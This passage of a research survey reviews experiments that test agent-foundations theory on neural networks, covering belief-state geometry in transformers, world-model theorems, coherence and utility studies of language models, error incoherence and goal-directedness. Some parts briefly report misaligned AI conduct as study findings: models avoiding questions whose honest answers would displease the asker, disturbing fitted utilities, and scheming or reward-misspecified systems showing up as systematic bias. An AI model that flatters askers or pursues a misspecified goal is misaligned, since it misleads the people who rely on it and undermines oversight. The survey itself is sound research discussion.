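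The theorem sets a minimum for how well that last step must go, given the measured errors and networks that make the same predictions. If recovery is worse than the bound allows, the likely explanation is that one of the measurements is wrong or that the networks' predictions differ, because the theorem itself is proved. The errors themselves are a stronger test of the hypothesis. If networks mostly rely on latents with large errors, or if latents with small errors carry over between networks no better than other directions that are equally easy to predict, the theory does not explain why concepts converge. Untrained networks would provide a baseline.

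One technical difficulty is that a single concept rarely explains the whole connection between two frames, so the experimenter would have to test a large group of latents together or control for everything else the frames share. Another is that information is hard to measure in high-dimensional data. If a predictor fails to find a connection between the frames, there may be none, or the predictor may be too weak. Artificial videos with known latents would help distinguish these cases.

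Wentworth expects that people will typically use natural latents in much this way, finding a signal inside a network by any available method and then checking it against the two conditions. When a reader asked whether the checks on a large model would be statistical or would rely on understanding its mechanism, he called that a big open question. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest is Wentworth's comparison of digit generators, which looked for rough versions of the two conditions in the images the networks produced, but not in the networks' internal concepts.

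## Belief-state geometry: a prediction about the inside of transformers

Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and their collaborators calculated the shape they expected to find inside trained networks before they looked for it. They used computational mechanics, which Filan (2024), in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, describes as a sub-field of physics that studies how to predict random processes. Shai had been interested in it during a decade in neuroscience without finding a use for it there. He and Riechers have since founded Simplex, an organisation that applies it to neural networks.

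### What an optimal predictor has to track

Suppose a machine has several hidden states. At each step it moves between states at random and emits a token, and an observer sees only the tokens. Even an observer who knows exactly how the machine works has to infer which state it is in. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Tracking this belief state can be much harder than running the machine, so predicting the tokens is often more complicated than generating them.

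Mess3, the process Shai and colleagues used most, has three states, here called A, B and C after the letter each is most likely to emit. At every step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075. An observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state, sees an A, and updates to 0.85 for A and 0.075 each for B and C. If the next letter is B, the observer updates as follows.

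| Step | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the letter A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allow for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiply by the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divide by the total (0.163) | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

In general, let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities that the machine moves from one given state to another and emits x. The new belief is

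η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Seeing a letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted towards that letter's corner. Applying the three maps repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal. Anyone who knows the machine's probabilities can draw this fractal without training a network.

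A theorem in computational mechanics also gives a reason to expect belief states inside a neural network. A recurrent network (one that carries a running state from token to token) can predict each next token as well as possible only if its state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the whole future. The belief state summarizes this information. Past and future are independent once it is known, so it meets the mediation condition for a natural latent.

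The theorem doesn't apply directly to transformers, because they can look back at earlier tokens. It also doesn't specify how a network should lay out its beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore had to assume that training comes close to optimal prediction and that a linear map can read the beliefs from the activations. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that predicts one of their processes perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the second assumption could easily have been false.

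### The 2024 experiment

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences, with a window of ten letters. They recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer passes to the next at each position. They then used linear regression to map these numbers to the correct belief states, minimizing the average squared error. When they plotted the result for the final layer, the predicted fractal appeared.

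The map has little freedom to create such a pattern. It can project the activations onto two dimensions and stretch or shift the result, but it can't bend anything. It has 130 adjustable numbers, while there are 88,572 sequences of one to ten letters. When the researchers fitted the map on 20 percent of the data, it worked about equally well on the rest. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which sequence belonged to which point, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal became sharper during training, along with the network's predictions.

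These controls show that the information is there, but they don't rule out the simpler theory that the network represents only next-letter probabilities. In Mess3, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same holds for B and C. A plot of next-letter probabilities is therefore the same fractal at about two-thirds the size, and a network that linearly represented only those probabilities would have passed the test.

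A second process, RRXOR, distinguishes the two theories. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor needs it to work out the third. RRXOR has 36 belief states, many with identical next-bit probabilities. The researchers compared the distances between pairs of states in the transformer with the distances the belief-state theory implies, and found an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). When they compared the transformer's distances with those between next-bit predictions instead, R² was 0.31.

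This is better evidence than the fractal, though the linear map had more freedom here. The beliefs appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers, which gives at least 256 numbers. A linear map from that many dimensions can send 36 distinct points almost anywhere, so a good fit may show only that the network distinguishes the 36 states, not that it arranges them in the predicted shape. Reassigning the 36 positions among the states would have tested this, but the paper's shuffling control was for Mess3. Still, the simpler theory gives no reason to expect the network to distinguish states that have the same next-bit prediction.

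### How much of it was predicted

A post of the same title by Shai (April 2024) calls the fractal an a priori prediction, which is fair. The researchers didn't publish the prediction before running the experiment, but Sarah Marzen and James Crutchfield had already described Mess3 and its geometry in 2017, for reasons unrelated to transformers. The shape follows from Mess3's probabilities, so nobody could have adjusted it to match the activations.

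The prediction did not specify where in the network the geometry would appear. The post reports that for some other processes, it was spread over earlier layers instead of appearing in the last one. The post suggests that this is because the last layer can discard differences between beliefs that lead to the same next-token prediction. This explanation follows naturally from the theory, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results. Shai later regretted leaving the RRXOR process out of the post.

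### How attention changes the shape

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, works in parallel. It adds up a contribution from every earlier position, and each contribution can use only what is stored there. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best estimate possible under this restriction. It starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each token, as if no other token had appeared:

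estimate = P(state) + sum over tokens of [P(state given that token) − P(state)]

For the letters A and B in the example above, this gives 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14, which aren't valid probabilities because one is negative. Across all sequences, the formula produces a different fractal from the full belief states. Piotrowski and colleagues found the formula's fractal in one-layer transformers just after attention, and the fractal of the full belief states after the next component, which processes each position separately. They mostly used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. This method doesn't use the correct beliefs, so it had less freedom than the 2024 regression.

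They also derived how much attention each earlier token should get. If x is the probability of moving to each other state, the weight should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back. At x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the measured weights matched it. When x is above 1/3 the factor is negative, so the weights should alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head should not be enough. Networks with one head did predict worse in this case, and networks with two heads split the positive and negative contributions between the heads, as the theory requires.

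The need for a second head was a risky prediction, but the decay was partly explained after the fact, because the researchers had noticed it in trained networks and used it to guess the form of the theory. The constrained shape also fits closely only when each state emits its own letter with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.6, which excludes the 0.85 used in the original experiment. The researchers cannot fully explain how the later component turns one fractal into the other.

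### Belief states that are not lists of probabilities

In its July 2025 progress report, Simplex (2025) describes a broader version of the theory. The original theory treated beliefs as probabilities of hidden states, which implied that they should lie in a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. But some random processes that would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states have a compact description if the state can be a more general kind of vector, like those in quantum mechanics. Networks trained on such processes represented the compact version, though no quantum physics takes place in them. The result means that a belief state is a summary of what the past reveals about the future, and only sometimes a list of probabilities.

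Simplex also applied the theory to data from several sources. In one experiment, each training sequence came from one of 29 coins, with probabilities of heads from 1/30 to 29/30. A network trained on these sequences should at first get worse at predicting flips of the fair coin. Before any flips, it should give heads a probability of 50 percent, but one head should raise the probability of another to about 66 percent, because the flip is evidence for coins biased towards heads. The network's expected error on the fair coin should rise from 1 bit to about 1.07 after one flip and about 1.09 after two or three, then fall. Simplex found this temporary rise in trained networks. The result supports the claim that networks update like Bayesian observers, but it concerns their behaviour and not their geometry, so it doesn't show how they store their beliefs.

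### Several processes at once

In 2024, Shai and colleagues inferred that a network with minimal error would need as many dimensions as the smallest generating machine has states. This would be a serious problem for language models, because a realistic machine for English would have far more states than any network has dimensions.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues revised this claim in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). They ran five processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional state, and combined the outputs into one of 432 tokens. Tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. They proved that keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information if the processes remain independent once the tokens are known.

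They predicted that transformers would use the smaller representation. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations, close to the 10 that the factored theory implies and far below the 135 needed to track every combination. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few to hold all 135, but a network with 480 gave similar results. The theory also requires the five beliefs to occupy perpendicular subspaces, and they approximately did. Some recurrent networks showed the same pattern, though it was less clear in wider ones.

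The design of transformers makes this less surprising. A transformer's last step adds up scores and exponentiates them to get probabilities. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so the network can combine five predictions by adding five sets of scores. Each process's belief also corresponds to its own next-output probabilities, so this experiment, like the one with Mess3, can't show that the network represents anything beyond the next token.

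A more informative test replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which made the separate beliefs inaccurate. Networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and those trained on noisier data expanded them only later. This resembles the order one would expect from singular learning theory, with a simple solution first and a more accurate one later, although Shai and colleagues attribute it to a bias in the architecture.

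### Language models and natural text

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a language model that Google trained on ordinary text. Nobody knows the hidden states of English, so Levinson had no known belief states to fit. Levinson instead grouped related features of the model's activations and looked for groups whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape. Levinson first tested this method on a small transformer with five known processes, and it recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61.

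It produced 13 candidates in Gemma. A triangle can also appear when several features cover different parts of a space, so Levinson tested whether a position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version of this test, while all three groups of randomly chosen features failed. But with only three random groups, all of them would fail about 29 percent of the time even if candidates and random groups were equally likely to pass.

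The most interesting candidate seemed to track grammatical person. Pushing the model's activations towards one corner changed the text in the expected direction 42 percent of the time, but one of the random groups reached 36 percent. Position predicted better than single features only near the corners, not in the middle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says it doesn't confirm that the model tracks beliefs.

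Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, supplied the missing answers by adding a hidden variable to the text. A language model wrote ordinary passages while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea could calculate what an ideal observer would believe at every token, and trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text.

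A linear map recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer. A control network trained on text that jumped between directions in no particular order reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the fit had little to do with the ring. The difference of 0.08 reflects knowledge of the ring. It disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at text before the first switch, where that knowledge doesn't help.

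Jerpelea also asked whether the eight directions lay on a ring inside the network. At first they seemed to, but the pattern could have come from the network's memory of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour of the current one. Without that memory, the ring disappeared from the main plot. A more targeted search still found a ring, and the true order of the directions fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, the true order did not fit best. Jerpelea cautions that this evidence is correlational and that an experiment with a variable planted in text doesn't show that models track the variables already there.

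Shai describes the whole programme as a bet that might not be useful at scale. So far nobody has predicted the shape of a naturally occurring belief in a language model and then found it.

### Evidence for a hidden common cause

Finding a belief in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, September 2026) tested whether a network uses its belief by changing the belief and measuring the consequences. The data were groups of three tokens, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. The cause was positive or negative with equal probability, and each effect matched it with probability p. If p is 0.8, one positive effect makes a positive cause 80 percent likely, two make it 94 percent likely, and two that disagree leave it at 50 percent.

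The researchers trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters. Every network learned three sets of symbols, with p at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For one set, it never had to predict the cause after seeing both effects during training. The networks still did this fairly well, but they were underconfident when the effects agreed. For each network, the researchers kept the checkpoint whose answers on unseen data were closest to the exact Bayesian ones, which may make the result look better than it is.

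Computational mechanics specifies which beliefs an ideal predictor would have in this task, but not how a network will handle cases absent from its training. Mohammadpour and Franke therefore added the hypothesis that tokens with similar roles would have similar representations, and the results supported it. The network's internal belief was cruder than the ideal one. Just after attention it had only three values (positive, negative and neutral), so one positive effect was represented the same way as two. A later step that rescales the activations supplied most of the missing strength, but it worked less well for the untrained cases.

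They then shifted the activations along this belief direction. If the network uses the belief, its predictions for the cause and for the unseen effect should change together. With p at 0.8, for example, raising the probability of a positive cause from 50 to 80 percent should raise that of a positive second effect from 50 to 68 percent. The predictions followed this rule closely, especially when p was high. The 2024 work had shown that beliefs were present but had not tested whether the network computed with them.

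Mohammadpour and Franke say their results do not transfer directly to large models. They suggest only that large models may generalise in a similar way, using similar representations and efficient approximations to Bayes' rule. They also point out that the data can't fully determine which variable is the cause, because other causal structures would produce the same statistics. A network that passes every test here has learned how the tokens depend on one another, but it may not have learned the causal structure behind them.

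### Beliefs without goals

For agent foundations, these experiments bear only on beliefs, which are one part of agency. The update rule contains observations and probabilities but no preferences. A farmer and a wedding planner may agree that there is a 70 percent chance of rain but want opposite weather. In the standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty, the best action depends on both a belief state and a reward function. The rule for updating the belief is the same for every reward function, so someone who could read an agent's belief state perfectly would still not know what it was trying to achieve.

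A language model complicates this because its beliefs can be about goals. What people write depends on what they want, so a good predictor of text should track the writer's goals. Simplex suggests that a prompt shifts a model's beliefs about which of many personas is writing. If a chatbot acts as the most likely persona, its belief about that persona's goals may help explain its behaviour. The theory describes how such a belief should change with evidence, but it doesn't explain how the belief comes to motivate action.

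The predictions are also less definite for systems trained to earn reward. Next-token training penalises a network for losing any distinction that will matter to later text. An agent trained on reward needs only the distinctions that affect its choices, so its beliefs could be much coarser than an ideal predictor's. Some theorists have tried to prove that capable agents need world models anyway. An experimenter could train agents on the same hidden process with different rewards and see which parts of the predicted belief-state geometry remain. The missing parts might provide some evidence about what each agent was trained to pursue.

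## Theorems about agents tested on language models and trained agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must know a great deal about its surroundings. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can estimate from them what every action does in every situation.

### The world-model theorem

Like the power-seeking theorems, this theorem concerns a Markov decision process. An action taken in one state leads to another state with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. It receives a goal instead of a reward. A goal is a sequence of things to bring about in order ("eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher") or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number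 of items in its longest sequence.

The agent may make mistakes. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If it also never randomises, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof is a procedure for finding P̂ from the agent's choice between two ways of meeting a goal. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed with probability 0.3. Its goal is either to press a red button and then succeed in at most r of 100 attempts to open the door, or to press a blue button and then succeed in more than r. The experimenter only needs to see which button it presses. When r is 0, a good agent presses blue. As r rises, a perfect agent switches to red at r = 30, the first value for which r or fewer successes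 are more likely than not. The estimate is then (30 − 0.5)/100, or 0.295. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 could switch anywhere from 29 to 31, which would give an estimate between 0.285 and 0.305. The general bound is looser and allows an error of about 0.05 here.

Described this way, the theorem is less surprising than its title. An agent that reliably wins bets about how often a door will open must in some sense encode how often it opens. The assumption that a general agent would win such bets is the strong claim. Richens and colleagues note that they proved only that the agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent whose goals all concern the next step, even if the agent is optimal.

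Experiments can test whether real agents meet this theorem's conditions, and whether the procedure still works on agents that don't. They can't refute the theorem itself. If an agent met the conditions and the estimate was still worse than the bound, there would have to be a mistake in the measurement or the proof.

### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They used a simpler version of the bet, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

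| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, however much experience they had, so their worst-case failure rate was 1. The theorem guarantees nothing for such agents. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low.

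Complete failure on some goals also doesn't show that an agent's beliefs are far off, because a tiny error in them can make its relative failure almost total. For example, if a transition has probability 0.5 and the agent believes it is 0.52, then given a choice between aiming for 600 successes in a row and 540 failures in a row, it will choose the successes, although the failures are about 10¹⁸ times more likely.

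A more serious limitation of the experiment appears in the appendix. The agents were model-based, meaning that they estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with those estimates. The procedure therefore recovered a world model that the researchers had built in. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, an agent visits each pair about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, which is almost exactly the error in the table.

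So the result supports the procedure, but it doesn't show that agents trained without a model acquire one. Testing that would require training an agent directly on goals and comparing the recovered probabilities with the true ones. Richens and colleagues suggest trying this on existing agents that follow instructions of this form. If those agents broke the theorem's conditions, a poor result wouldn't refute the theorem, but it would mean that the theorem has little bearing on the agents people build.

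The theory has since changed, though not because of the experiment. Santiago Cifuentes of Dovetail, Alex Altair's group, removed two of the assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). The new version covers agents that randomise, provided their failure rate is below 1/2. This limit makes sense because an agent that picks a button by tossing a coin wins half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance, yet nothing can be learned from its choice. For the robot above, the guaranteed bound on the error rises from about 0.05 to 0.08. Cifuentes also showed that competence on simpler goals, with only two alternative sequences each, is enough.

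*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem to motivate training a language model to simulate the environments in which agents work, but this doesn't test the theorem. If a capable agent must have the information anyway, the theorem alone can't show that giving it a separate simulator will help.

### What coherence arguments prove

Other theorems concern an agent's preferences. Suppose someone prefers a flat in Oslo to one in Rome, Paris to Oslo, and Rome to Paris, and will pay €10 for each swap to a flat they prefer. Starting in Rome, they move to Oslo, then Paris, then back to Rome, and end up in the same flat with €30 less. Economists call this a money pump. Coherence arguments generalise this example to show that an agent whose preferences are inconsistent in certain ways can be led into a guaranteed loss.

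If an agent can compare any two outcomes in a finite list and its preferences never form a cycle, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if the agent also meets two further conditions on how it treats gambles, it acts as though it were maximising expected utility.

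The loss in the example depends on a trader offering the right swaps in the right order and a customer accepting each one without looking ahead. A customer who noticed the pattern could refuse the third swap and keep the odd preferences. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also avoid certain losses by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

The theorem also doesn't cover training. Concluding that trained systems become consistent requires the further assumption that inconsistency reduces their reward during training, and a network that never meets the trader loses no reward through its circular preferences. Finally, the theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, so somebody could remove the inconsistency by describing the flat-swapper as a person who enjoys moving house. Richens and colleagues similarly object to theorems that infer an agent's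 beliefs and utilities from its choices, since such theorems can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random.

No pattern of answers from a language model can therefore contradict a coherence theorem, but experiments can test the additional claim that more capable systems have more consistent preferences.

### Preferences and scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this claim on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They put each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. Then they looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices, treating each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model picks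 x over y is then

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would make 25 percent of triples cyclic. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

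In one of the better-controlled tests, Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which an intermediate state leads to a good or bad ending with some probability. Larger models' valuations of the intermediate states were closer to what one would expect if the models valued those states as means to the endings. The effect vanished when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the models were not simply giving consistent valuations regardless of the facts.

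Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answer to a direct question might contradict this.

Readers objected that the order of the options often influenced an answer more than their content did. Mazeika and colleagues responded that a model that always picks the first option is expressing indifference, which their averaging records as 50–50. This convention is reasonable, but it is a bridging assumption, because the same data could mean that the model isn't comparing the outcomes at all.

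The model's answers in this study had no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Each model made 900 choices between questions to answer and 720 between pieces of professional work. Circular preferences again became rarer as capability rose, which supports the original finding with different materials and a more realistic kind of choice. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome, and preferred questions reverse-engineered from what models write when free to write anything.

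### Small changes to the options

Random triples are an easy test because most of the 500 outcomes differ greatly in appeal, and circular preferences are most likely among options that are nearly equal. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked at finer differences. They took outcomes from the same set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variants of each, three with less of whatever made it desirable and three with more. After checks, they had 100 of these seven-step ladders. They compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should not become less likely to pick the outcome when the outcome improves.

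When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time on average. But when they compared the steps with the unrelated statements, only 59.5 percent of their seven-step curves rose or stayed level at every step. The table gives this percentage for the models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
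|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The middle-sized model in the GPT-5.4 family was the most consistent, which is evidence that consistency does not simply rise with scale. Reasoning helped in five of the six cases, but not with GLM-4.5.

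The measure is flawed for this comparison because a curve passes if it never falls, so a model that doesn't respond to the improvements at all gets a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its curves were also notably flat. A statistical test found a significant trend in only 58 percent of its comparisons with reasoning on, the lowest figure for any model. GLM-4.5's base version, before any training as an assistant, passed just 10 percent of the time, though its curves rose fairly smoothly apart from small dips. The ladders show that a utility function fitted to one set of outcomes can be misleading about slight variations on them, but they are weaker evidence about which models are the most coherent.

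*Utility Engineering* and *Incoherent Values?* can both be right, because models may rank very different outcomes reliably but close ones inconsistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar inconsistency in models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. The difference between two stated prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one thing for the other, but no single utility function reproduced the models' answers.

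### Whether the preferences motivate anything

For safety, whether a utility function predicts what a model does elsewhere matters more than whether it fits the model's answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese for a supposed competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models compared the work without knowing which outcome each piece was meant to fund.

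Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, with a confidence interval that included 50 percent. The models could have done better, because when they were told how important it was to perform well, their work won 76.8 percent of comparisons with the ordinary version. When the sponsor's cause was one that developers train models to avoid, such as a harmful one, the work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

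Ackerman and Zhou's null result is convincing because these controls show that the tasks and judges could detect a difference. It doesn't contradict any theorem. A perfect utility maximiser with no aversion to effort would do its best for any outcome it preferred to none, so the two versions would be equally good. Current models clearly weren't doing their best, but nobody knows how averse to effort they are, if at all. A defender of the coherence arguments could also say that a model trained to be helpful has a strong preference for doing good work, which outweighs its other preferences. The result does count against one reading of *Utility Engineering*, that the fitted utilities are goals the model pursues wherever it can.

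*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out the converse problem, that a model can satisfy the axioms of rationality whatever its objectives are. It also cites an experiment in which language models applied Bayes' rule badly but improved dramatically after researchers trained them on a Bayesian model's predictions. So training can produce consistency, at least when researchers aim for it.

### Systematic and random errors

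In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. If more capable systems instead pursued goals more consistently, one might expect their mistakes to become more systematic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellows programme that Sohl-Dickstein co-authored, made the theory measurable.

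They used the statistical identity

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too high has a squared error of 4, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. One that reads 2 degrees too high half the time and 2 degrees too low the other half has the same squared error, all from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model that seeks the wrong goal every time is like the first thermometer.

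The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The random share of errors grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were again more random, but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

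This still doesn't establish that long reasoning causes randomness. Longer reasoning may instead result from the model's greater uncertainty on those attempts. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* also objects that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is true.

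The evidence on model size is more mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors on easy questions were less random. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, transformers learned to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the transformers grew, so they learned the optimiser's goal sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

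RobertM sharply criticized the wider claim in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. In one hypothetical example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it was hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One commenter recalled McDermott's warning about giving a program's parts impressive names, and thought "incoherence" was an example.

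The authors largely conceded this point. One of them wrote in reply to *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise, and that the writing had in places overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein defended the rest. He said that a scheming AI would show up as bias, because it would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. He also argued that two of the three comparisons by size or intelligence clearly support the theory. But one of those two uses the artificial task, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by how intelligent or incoherent they seemed. The third comparison, the only one in which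 language models answer real questions, had mixed results.

The results of *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues) and *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues) are compatible. *Utility Engineering* averages over repeated answers to find a stable ranking, which removes the randomness that *The Hot Mess of AI* measures. A model could rank outcomes without any cycles in its preferences and still fail at long tasks in a different way each time.

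All the tasks also had correct answers that the models had been trained to give. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing, as in the gridworld experiment where the mouse learned to head for the corner whether or not the cheese was there. The study therefore provides little evidence about this kind of failure, which is the one that worries alignment researchers most.

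A commenter on RobertM's critique said that no result of this kind could settle the matter. The original argument links coherence to the ability to plan, carry out and adapt long projects, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about existing systems. Whether transformers acquire this ability as they grow, or only after some later change in training, would then be a question of timing. This is close to Altair's view that current models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand. The position is consistent, but someone who holds it can't count *Utility Engineering* as support either. It would be easier to test if its defenders named a kind of task, such as a month-long project, that no system could complete while its choices remained inconsistent.

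### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to define how strongly a system pursues a goal. In 2024 Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that starts from a known goal and asks how much it helps to predict the system's behaviour. One imagines an agent that chooses each action a with a probability p(a) proportional to e^(β × value of a), where β is the strength of its pursuit. One then finds the β that best predicts what the system actually does. The score is the average of

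log₂( p(a) × number of available actions )

which is zero if the goal predicts no better than random guessing. Suppose a mouse sees cheese in the left or right room, with equal probability. If it always goes to the cheese, it scores 1 bit. If it does so 80 percent of the time it scores 0.28 bits, and if it chooses at random it scores nothing.

A low score could mean that the mouse doesn't care about cheese or that it has poor eyesight. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier measures, including this one, for failing to separate goal-directedness from capability. It instead measures how fully a model uses its abilities. The researchers gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks that involved gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. They measured the necessary skills separately on smaller tasks, predicted how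 well each model would do if it used those skills fully, and compared the prediction with its actual performance. Most models did worse than predicted, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference.

A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from plain performance. This gives theorists some reason to keep the concept, even though no theorem predicted the result. No score could have refuted the definition, but if a model's goal-directedness had varied wildly from task to task, there would have been little reason to treat it as a trait of the model.

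Choosing which goal to test for remains a problem. A mouse that always turns left scores zero bits of goal-directedness if the goal is cheese, but one bit if the goal is being on the left. With enough candidate goals, almost any regular behaviour will score well on at least one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness depends on the observer.

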